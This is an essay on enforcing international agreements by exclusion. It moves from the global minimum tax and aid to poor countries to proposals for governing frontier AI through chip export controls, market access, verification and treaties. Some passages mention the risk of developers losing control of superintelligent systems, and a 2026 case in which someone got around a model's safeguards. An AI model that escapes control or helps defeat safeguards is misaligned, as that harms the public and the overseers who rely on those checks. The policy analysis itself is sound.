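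The exemption also gives an island that hosts mostly American companies a reason to keep its low rate, which is the behaviour the agreement was supposed to end. If the island adopts a top-up tax, the French group pays nothing extra, because it would otherwise have paid the $10 million to another country, but the American group pays $10 million more. How much harm this does will depend on how many low-tax countries repeal their top-up taxes or decide not to adopt one.

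The minimum tax still applies in full to multinational groups from Europe, Japan and many other places. But the United States obtained its exemption with a threat it never had to carry out. The governments it threatened had a larger combined economy and could have collected the tax within their own borders without American consent, but they preferred to avoid a conflict.

### Who would enforce payments to poor countries?

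The incentives in Pogge's, Wenar's, and Barry and Reddy's plans are less favourable than those in the minimum tax.

| Proposal | Who must act | What the enforcer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Pogge's dividend | Every country that trades with the offender | Its collection costs |
| Limits on the borrowing privilege | Lenders | Less risk of losing their money |
| Wenar's ban and trust | Countries that import resources | Nothing, and it may pay more for oil |
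| Barry and Reddy's labour plan | Rich importing countries | Nothing, and it gives up tariff revenue |
| Global minimum tax | Countries where a group operates | The missing tax |

A country keeps the money it collects by enforcing the minimum tax, but it would send the money abroad if it enforced Pogge's dividend. The people who would gain from enforcing the dividend live in poor countries, whose governments have little market access to withhold. The UN's least developed countries together buy between 1 and 2 per cent of the world's imports. If they bought $30 billion of American goods a year and tried to collect an unpaid $290 billion, even a 100 per cent duty that didn't reduce purchases would raise only about a tenth of the debt in a year, and their own people would pay much of the duty.

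Some poor countries control resources that others need. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries, and the price rose sharply after it stopped exports in February 2025, a ban it later replaced with quotas. But the revenue from higher prices goes to Congo or its rulers and doesn't help countries without minerals. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 had the same limitation, since many of the countries it hurt were poor oil importers.

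The minimum tax does less for poor countries than its name suggests. The country where a company records its profit, often a tax haven, has the first right to collect the tax needed to reach the minimum rate. The country of the company's head office, usually a rich one, comes second. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka declined to join the 2021 agreement, and African tax officials had wanted a rate of at least 20 per cent.

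The new rules can help poor countries collect more tax from foreign companies. Many of these countries have used tax holidays to attract foreign mines and factories, but another government may now collect the tax they waive. Where that would happen, a poor country can end a large European company's tax holiday and collect the tax itself without becoming less attractive to investors. Because of the American exemption, ending an American company's tax holiday can still make the country less attractive.

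Governments could try using the same method for transfers by sending part of the missing tax to a poverty fund. In the example, Germany and Japan might keep $2 million of the $10 million and pass on $8 million. Enforcement would still pay for itself, and the island would still gain nothing by keeping its rate low. But the island could respond by collecting the $10 million itself, leaving nothing for the fund. To keep the money coming, governments would have to make the island share its own tax revenue, and would then face the same enforcement problem as Pogge.

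Exclusion is better suited to enforcing rules about what companies from rich countries may do than rules about what rich countries must give. Kenya, for instance, could itself enforce a tax on the profits that a company earns from selling there, because the company needs Kenya's permission to operate. The size of Kenya's market would limit how much it could collect, so the poorest countries would still gain least.

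Many developing countries want such changes to tax rules, and in 2024 they won a United Nations vote to negotiate a new tax convention, due to be finished in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. Nagel ended his essay by predicting that global institutions would probably begin by serving the most powerful states, and that demands for justice would come later, once those institutions had real authority. The minimum tax fits the first part of that prediction. For the second part to come true, poorer countries will need rules they can enforce in their own markets, or the support of enough rich governments to make refusal expensive.

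## Proposals to enforce rules on advanced AI through market access and chips

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would use market access as leverage, as Kenya could to tax foreign companies. Under these proposals, a country could sell AI products abroad, or buy the computer chips that the best AI systems need, only if it accepted common safety rules. No group of states has adopted such a scheme, so the case for them rests on comparisons with older regimes and on reasoning about what governments would do.

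Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies train these models by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. Engineers measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about a thousand trillion of these a second, so 1,000 H100s would need about twelve days at full speed to perform 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion).

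Many proposals cover only models trained with more than a set number of operations, because that number roughly indicates what a model can do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, also report that compute is practical to regulate because governments can detect it, count it and deny it to others. A seller can refuse to ship a chip, whereas any country can use a published algorithm.

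Safety rules for frontier AI provide a public good. A government that lets its companies skip safety tests may attract investment, but people everywhere share the risk that a company loses control of an untested model or that someone uses one to make a biological weapon.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify the countries that meet them. The scheme would not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

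To qualify, a country might have to require licences for training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, running a company that trains large models, and operating a data centre with more than about 1,000 chips. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers. The organisation would check that regulators enforced these laws and could monitor companies for small states that could not afford their own agencies.

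Certified countries would then bar imports of AI products if any part of the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.

Suppose a company in Singapore sells translation software in Europe, and the software runs on a model trained in an uncertified country. If European governments apply the import rule, the company must change models or lose its European customers. If it changes models, the original developer loses a customer in Singapore, even if Singapore has banned nothing. Companies would spread the penalty through their choice of suppliers, much as banks spread the effects of a Financial Action Task Force listing.

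Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries rather than companies, partly to protect secrets. National regulators would deal with the companies, and an international organisation would deal with the regulators. If international inspectors examined the leading models closely, they might learn how to build them, and some governments might join to gain that knowledge. The disadvantage, as in aviation, is that a careful developer loses its foreign customers if its government is careless.

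As evidence that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues note that the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. They add that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to assess. AI licensing could have the same weakness, since a government can pass the required law and then enforce it leniently against its most successful company.

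### Making the trade bans a condition of certification

In the basic version of the plan, each certified country decides for itself whether to adopt the trade bans, so each can leave enforcement to the others. In the ten-state example, a member lost 0.2 for every outsider it penalised. If eight states have joined and two haven't, a member that keeps trading with both outsiders avoids losing 0.4 while the other seven keep enforcing the bans.

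Trager and colleagues' stronger version closes this loophole. After a preparation period, a country must write the trade bans into its law or lose its certification. In the example, a member that dropped its bans would still save 0.4, but it would now face bans from the other seven members, costing it 0.8 each, or 5.6 in total.

This makes enforcement the default. Once the bans are part of every member's law, officials apply them as soon as a country loses its certificate. Governments that wanted to spare the offender would have to organise to change the rules.

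A strict rule can also make the agreement easier to break. Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that reduces the agreement to its weaker version or ends it. They do not work through the steps, but the ten-state example suggests how this might happen. Suppose one large economy counts as four of the ten states and six smaller ones count as one each. While everyone belongs, a smaller state gets 5 inside the agreement and would get 1.8 outside it. If the large economy leaves, each smaller state has only five partners left, so it gets 0.2 by staying and 1 by leaving. Each further departure makes staying less attractive to the rest.

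Governments might prefer to weaken the rule before they had to apply it. Members would have to stop buying AI products from the departing state, and if that state were the United States, many of their companies would lose models they used every day. Few governments retaliated against American tariffs in 2025, so members would probably agree to make the bans optional. Trager and colleagues also expect the stronger version to need more political will at the start, but they note that shipping rules have successfully used a similar requirement.

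### Whether trade law would allow the bans

Trager and colleagues think WTO rules would probably permit the bans under the exceptions for protecting life and for national security. When judges decide whether a restriction is necessary, they weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly an important aim, and an agreed international standard would help show that a ban was not disguised protectionism.

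The shrimp rulings suggest a problem with certifying whole countries. An AI import ban would shut out carefully tested models from uncertified countries, just as the first American ban shut out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets. Supporters of country certification could answer that an importing government can inspect a net but can't judge a model without help from a competent regulator in the country where the company trained it.

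That answer is persuasive for a model sold as a service but much weaker for a car designed with the help of an uncertified model, because the car itself poses no extra danger. Importers could limit the ban to models and the software built on them, which would be easier to defend but would hurt an uncertified country less.

### Chips and shared benefits as a reward

A country that sells little AI abroad has little to lose from an import ban, but it may still want chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes an agreement based on access to chips, led by the United States and its democratic allies. The title refers to Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered to share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

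Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes and to sharing its benefits, especially with poorer members. They would also commit to keeping dangerous capabilities from non-members, mainly by controlling exports of chips and access to large data centres. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

The sharing is meant to compensate states for accepting the other two commitments, as the Multilateral Fund did under the Montreal Protocol. O'Keefe suggests it could include cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity and cash. He wants the countries that would receive these benefits to help design them, because many poorer countries feel that similar promises about nuclear energy were not fully kept.

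He also warns that a state might take the benefits and then leave. A government that has received a shipment of chips, or a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), keeps them after expulsion. A provider can, however, cut off access to a model over the internet or to computing time in another member's data centre. Such access gives the other members continuing leverage, as the European Union's yearly payments to its members do. But a recipient may not want its hospitals or schools to depend on a service that others can cut off.

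O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. If China could never qualify, losing access to chips would give it no reason to adopt safety rules, and the scheme would be an ordinary embargo. Existing American policy leans towards judging countries by their politics. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Biden administration's 2025 rule on chip exports sorted countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. The Trump administration soon moved to repeal it. CEPA describes Pax Silica, a newer US-led alliance on AI supply chains, as favouring countries whose foreign policy matches Washington's.

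*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI and a Secure Chips Agreement to bar countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. The plan is modeled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections while keeping the right to nuclear energy. Because it gives importing countries a clear condition to meet, the plan is a better example of enforcement by exclusion than an alliance limited to friendly countries.

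Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would require member states to pause work on any model that government institutes judged too dangerous. The institutes would test models trained above a set amount of compute. The provisions in the proposal offer no chips or market access to states that join. But after reviewing other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues name shared benefits and trade as the most promising incentives, so a government negotiating the treaty could add either one.

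### Agreements to stop the most dangerous development

Some researchers think licences and tests are not enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long argued that nobody knows how to control such a system. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². The higher limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, so the ban would stop companies from repeating training runs they have already done.

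Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. At full speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. But the researchers estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years of that trend, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. The researchers would therefore restrict some research as well as computing power.

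Under one proposal, a coalition of countries with an agreement on advanced AI would start with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment for countries outside the agreement. Members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If these incentives failed, the coalition could turn to economic sanctions and then to stronger means of disrupting a dangerous project.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let only the treaty's members own and operate potentially dangerous AI chips. Members could sell chips and chip-making machines to one another but not to outsiders. According to the draft's notes, members would usually approve sales of chips but look harder at sales of the machines, because chips last only a few years, while a country that joined, built a factory and then left could go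 on making chips for much longer.

Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though according to the notes members could stop this if necessary. Allowing it helps enforcement, because an outsider that rents computing power has less reason to build its own data centres and would lose that power if members cut it off. But it also makes staying outside easier, so fewer countries may feel they need to join.

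The two drafts need more complete compliance than any trade regime has achieved. The world still gets most of the benefit if nine of ten countries cut their emissions, but if nine of ten hold back from superintelligence and the tenth builds it, the others may have gained only time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt in the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt in both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. Losing access to chips may persuade most governments to join, but by this reasoning it would have to persuade or stop every government able to build superintelligence.

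### What middle powers could do with their markets

Countries such as Canada, Brazil and South Korea have large economies but don't lead the development of frontier AI. They can refuse to let an American or Chinese company sell a model to their citizens, even though they can't stop the company from training it.

The European Union, a much larger market, already does this. Its AI Act keeps systems that break its rules out of the EU market, wherever they come from, and sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues compare this with Trager and colleagues' import ban.

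The EU's rule resembles its carbon border charge, since it applies to what a company sells in Europe. A developer can comply by keeping a risky model off the European market while using it at home. A market rule like this therefore offers little protection against a model that causes harm before anyone sells it, or that its developer never sells. Certification is closer to Nordhaus's climate club, because a country must regulate all its frontier developers before any of them can sell freely.

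A single middle power's market may also be too small to change what a developer does. Suppose a company earns a profit of $2 billion a year in each such country, and meeting strict safety standards would cost it $5 billion a year. If one country requires the standards, the company loses less by leaving. If three countries require the same ones, leaving costs $6 billion and complying is cheaper. If each country set different standards, the company might have to pay for compliance three times. This is the best reason for middle powers to agree on common tests, even without the United States or China.

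States could put those tests into trade agreements. Trager and colleagues suggest that groups of aligned states could use such agreements to enforce stricter standards among themselves, on top of a global minimum. Trade agreements already have dispute procedures, and their members have benefits to lose. A procedure like the one for Mexican factories, which targets a single workplace, might let one member challenge conditions at a particular data centre.

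Current trade agreements contain few provisions for enforcing rules on AI. In a 2020 digital trade agreement, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore promised only to "endeavour" to promote ethical rules for AI. Some agreements make enforcement harder. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada stops a government from demanding a program's source code as a condition of allowing it into the market, although regulators may ask for the code in a specific investigation. Canada could still require safety tests that don't reveal the code.

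Middle powers also have reasons to hesitate. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle both images and text in the EU, because it found European regulation unpredictable. A country that loses access to good models may fall behind its competitors. An AI company's home government may also retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A group of countries could resist such pressure better than one, but only if its members refused separate deals.

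### Who must join and what they would withhold

| Proposal | Who must join first | What members withhold | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Countries with large markets for AI | Sales of AI products; optionally chips and models | Uncertified countries |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries that control the supply of advanced chips | Advanced chips | Countries without a certified system |
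| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies in Asia and Europe | Chips, data centres, frontier software and shared benefits | Non-members and expelled members |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | The United States and China | Nothing in the listed provisions | Nobody |
| Scher and colleagues' halt | The United States and China | Chips and chip-making equipment | Countries outside the agreement |
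| Market rules of middle powers | Several countries with a common standard | The right to sell AI | Companies that don't comply |

An import ban on AI matters most to a country whose companies sell AI abroad, and much less to one that builds AI mainly for its own use. Refusing to supply chips hurts any country that must buy them, even if it exports no AI. Withholding chips is therefore the better penalty against a government that wants AI for power rather than profit.

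Founders that bar uncertified AI deny their own companies some useful products, while founders that withhold chips cost their chipmakers sales. Neither penalty raises revenue, unlike the tariffs in Nordhaus's club. But a government that fears a rival's AI may want to deny the rival chips anyway. Chip controls therefore resemble the Montreal Protocol's import ban, which each party had its own reason to carry out. The same fear may make the government reluctant to restore supply once the rival complies, and a rival that expects this has little reason to comply.

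### Would states that see the danger need penalties?

Some critics think these plans put too much weight on penalties. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a US race claim, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The paper adds that a government in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of the system. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge might gain enough power to end democracy at home.

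Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if they expected others to. Suppose a government assigns a value of 4 to both sides holding back, 3 to racing alone, 1 to both racing, and 0 to holding back alone. It does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Inspections could raise its confidence enough for it to hold back, even without a penalty for racing.

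In the ten-state example, trade penalties made states that had been tempted to free ride want to do what most others did. Katzke and Futerman argue that in a race to superintelligence, the danger itself has that effect. They still discuss enforcement and verification, but on their account less enforcement is needed.

The argument depends on governments accepting how dangerous the race is. If officials believe they can win and keep control, they may value racing alone at 6 instead of 3. They would then race regardless of what their rival did, and only a penalty worth more than 2 would make mutual restraint hold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that such governments would be mistaken, but an agreement has to work with the beliefs governments hold.

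Others doubt that trade could restrain a government that expects to gain military dominance. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the main restraint will be deterrence. A state that seems close to dominating the others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking its data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It still supports excluding terrorists and rogue states from access to chips.

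Deterrence has an advantage over trade penalties because one capable rival can make the threat without a coalition. But Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat as one of the main dangers of a race, since a government might wrongly expect a limited strike to stay limited. Deterrence also suits only a few very large projects that a rival can see and is willing to attack. No government will bomb a data centre over a skipped safety test, so ordinary rules about testing and licensing would still need a milder penalty. Most of these plans rely on the loss of customers or chips for that.

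## Is there enough leverage to enforce rules on advanced AI?

To enforce an AI agreement by exclusion, its members would have to withhold something that other governments want and can't easily replace. Advanced chips come closest. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier AI. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory used with the chips. If the American, Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean governments acted together, they could stop almost any other country from buying the best new chips.

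Existing computing power is concentrated too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Epoch could count only the clusters it knew about, so China's share may be higher. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

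An agreement on frontier AI could work with far fewer members than a climate treaty, but the United States, which has the most computing power, would be the hardest country to exclude. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory slow American AI development by withholding chips, chipmaking machines and memory. But Taiwan buys its weapons from the United States and South Korea hosts American troops, so neither is likely to withhold supplies if an American company skips a safety test.

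China is trying to make its own chips. Huawei sells the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, but its manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines than TSMC does, which limits output. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. That December, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the machine that only ASML sells. It had not yet produced a working chip, and the government wanted one by 2028. Chinese regulators have also discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, presumably to create customers for domestic ones. The Chinese government is therefore already preparing to manage without the benefit that an agreement would threaten to withhold.

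### What China can withhold in return

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory robots. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. Within weeks, Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory because it could not get enough magnets.

That September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In October China announced that even foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export some goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three weeks later, and each government suspended its new rule for a year. The wider trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen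 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

China can therefore make a technology embargo expensive for the country that imposes it, and it has already persuaded the United States to suspend an export control. It threatened countermeasures again in November 2026, after the United States tightened its chip rules, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An agreement that relied on withholding chips from China would need members that had other sources of rare earths or were willing to go without Chinese supplies for some time.

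### How AI gets past trade controls

Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Running at full speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the EU's extra requirements, in just over three weeks.

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without smuggling them. Export controls applied to shipments, so a company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in a South-East Asian data centre. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese firms tried to reserve such capacity before the United States acted.

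A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed part of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

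The BIS rule's limit on rented computing power equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, these chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would ban any training run larger than that, so a safety agreement as strict as theirs would need a much lower limit.

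Open-weight models are even harder to control because anyone with enough computing power can download the published weights and run them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. On that estimate, a country that lost access to every closed model would be set back only about four months.

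The gap is wider on some dangerous tasks. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced an open-weight model, Kimi K3, and British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability on a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven. Losing access to closed models might therefore matter more to a government's cyber forces than to its hospitals or schools.

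Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Researchers published the methods and programmers shared the software, so the government had largely given up the controls by 2000. Governments could still stop developers from releasing new weights, as China could with Moonshot, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

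Open weights would also weaken Trager and colleagues' import ban. If a Singaporean company translates documents for European customers with an open model on its own computers, no shipment crosses a border and the customers can't easily tell which model it used. Regulators would have to rely on companies to declare which models they use, then audit some companies and fine those that lied. This could work for large firms with a reputation to protect, but would work much less well for small ones that sell over the internet.

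Gomes adds that restrictions may make the danger harder to see, because some people who can't use a monitored service will run an open model that nobody monitors. They can also remove its safety training cheaply. Gomes therefore argues for letting open models circulate widely and building safeguards into the hardware that runs them. But widely available open models would make exclusion a weaker penalty, since a country outside the agreement would still have a good substitute.

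### What inspectors can check

Members can penalise a breach only if they can detect it. A customs officer can inspect a shrimp net, but a data centre training a banned model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China might check on each other. The easiest part of this is finding the chips. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting chips in data centres and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. New chips could also report their own location, but engineers would first have to make them harder to tamper with.

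Inspectors would then have to check that nobody was using the chips for a banned training run. A data centre could keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors could confirm enough of it to rule out a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Over 100 days, the chips could run for a total of 24 million chip-hours, and a banned run would need about 2.8 million. If inspectors can confirm how 90 per cent of the chip-hours were used, the remaining 2.4 million are too few for a banned run.

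A stricter limit is harder to verify. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a banned run needs only about 280,000 hours, so inspectors must account for nearly 99 per cent of the time. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the recorded work on computers that both governments trust not to leak secrets, but admit these would be difficult to build. A developer could also divide a run among several sites, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres too.

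To check safety tests, inspectors would need to know that the model a company submitted was the one it used. Even then, a genuine result might not show that the model was safe, because the tests are immature.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or restrict AI and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that reliably count their own operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Meanwhile, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require such features in every chip. So far, regulators in the United States, the EU and Britain have relied on figures that developers report themselves.

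Scher and Thiergart still think verification is feasible if governments want it enough, because inspections, interviews and whistleblower protection can partly replace the missing technology. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the consent of the governments being checked. An agreement could therefore treat refusing to admit inspectors as a breach in itself, much as Cambodia gave export licences only to factories that let the ILO in. Members would then only have to decide whether a government had let inspectors in, which is much easier than proving what happened inside.

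Countries other than the United States and China could carry out some of the checks. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India could gain influence by certifying AI systems when the two powers don't trust each other's claims. But Tran also describes these countries as hedging by delaying commitments to keep access to both powers' technology. That makes them better candidates for inspecting than for imposing penalties.

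### Has conditional access enforced an agreed rule?

Governments have already used access to AI as leverage, but most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 served one state's policy rather than enforcing a rule that others had accepted.

| Case | Who set the condition? | Did it concern AI safety? | How could someone regain access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | The United States | Mostly not | Case-by-case licences |
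| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | The United States | Yes | American officials decided, without published criteria |
| Pax Silica | The United States and its partners | No | By offering something the group needs |
| EU powers over AI models | The EU's members and parliament | Yes | By fixing the fault |

The United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022 and has often changed the terms. In 2025 it approved as many as 35,000 Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). In January 2026 American officials agreed to consider selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case.

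Under a draft American rule in March 2026, no one could have received more than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips unless foreign governments gave security assurances and buyers invested in American AI. Officials withdrew the draft within days of press reports. A Chinese university has an interest in criticising American policy, but Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, also worried that the draft would serve as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". Its conditions resemble a commercial bargain more than a common rule.

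The November 2026 rule comes closer to a general condition. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that officials will consider how well each country enforces export controls, and that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A government can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting chips by policing its data centres better. The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This suggests that access to chips can influence importing countries, though Malaysia may have had other reasons to act.

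However, the condition is about keeping chips away from China, so a country could meet it without regulating AI safety. The rule also exempts recipients with American headquarters or parent companies that meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian-owned data centre needs a licence while its American-owned competitor may not, which gives the Malaysian owner good reason to suspect protectionism.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that officials acted because someone had found a way around the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department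 exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

The episode shows that a government can cut off a model within days. The tighter safeguards suggest that losing customers can change a developer's conduct within weeks. But Anthropic had to obey American law, so this was closer to domestic regulation. The foreign users had broken no rule. Officials had published no criteria for losing or regaining access, and at first they made no exception for allies.

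France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this risk to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, which encouraged Europe and China to build their own systems. Governments that expect to lose access for reasons they can't control have more incentive to look for substitutes than to follow the supplier's rules.

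The United States launched the Pax Silica group in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories and says that countries appear to qualify through what they can contribute, such as Japan's chip industry or Qatar's capital. Members receive help buying American AI products. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make the most important machines and chips, take part without having signed, and the members still depend on outsiders for minerals. The group has no safety rule, but if it adopted one, it could withhold benefits from a country that broke it.

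**The European market.** In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If necessary, it can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. The rules were public in 2024 and apply equally to European and foreign developers. Of the four cases, this is the closest to enforcing an agreed rule, but the agreement is among EU members, and neither the United States nor China accepted it. The penalty also falls on a company, and its government might not care enough to change its own policy.

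The United States could also use its leverage against these rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Europe needs American-designed chips to run its own AI, so if it withdrew a popular American model from its market, it could lose access to those chips as well as the model.

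### What could bind the United States or China?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement in which NATO members and China cap the computing power used to train a model. Assuming that no member can shut down another's data centres, Finke expects the great powers to face only minor material pressure and to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

This is an assumption about a future treaty, so it doesn't prove that trade penalties would fail, but the way the United States now uses its chip controls gives it some support. In the example of two governments tempted to race, a government that valued racing alone at 6 and mutual restraint at 4 needed a penalty of more than 2 to hold back. Losing chips counts as such a penalty only if the government could have kept them by holding back. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China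 whether or not Chinese companies test their models, so the penalty for skipping the tests is zero.

The United States could change this by selling China chips worth 3 for as long as China held back. Restraint would then be worth 7 to China, compared with 6 for racing. China might take the chips and then leave, the danger O'Keefe warned of, so renting it computing power in other countries would be safer. The November rule restricts such renting, but officials could still grant licences in return for a safety commitment.

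Finding a penalty for the United States is harder. China could withhold rare earths and the EU could restrict American models, but both would expect retaliation. The United States also broke trade promises to most of the world in 2025 and still obtained favourable deals, so a damaged reputation probably would not restrain it. Finke notes that reputation matters more if states expect to keep gaining from trade with one another, and that advanced AI might reduce those gains.

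Penalties also need to take effect quickly. Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. The WTO dispute over meat labels took seven years, so a penalty that depends on a long legal procedure like that would come too late. Withholding an essential supply can work fast enough, as China's rare-earth controls hurt American factories within weeks.

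Finke's treaty also depends on its members believing that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Governments that believed this would want the agreement to succeed and might accept intrusive inspections. They would still need to use exclusion against countries that stayed outside, which would probably depend more on imported chips than the United States or China does.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

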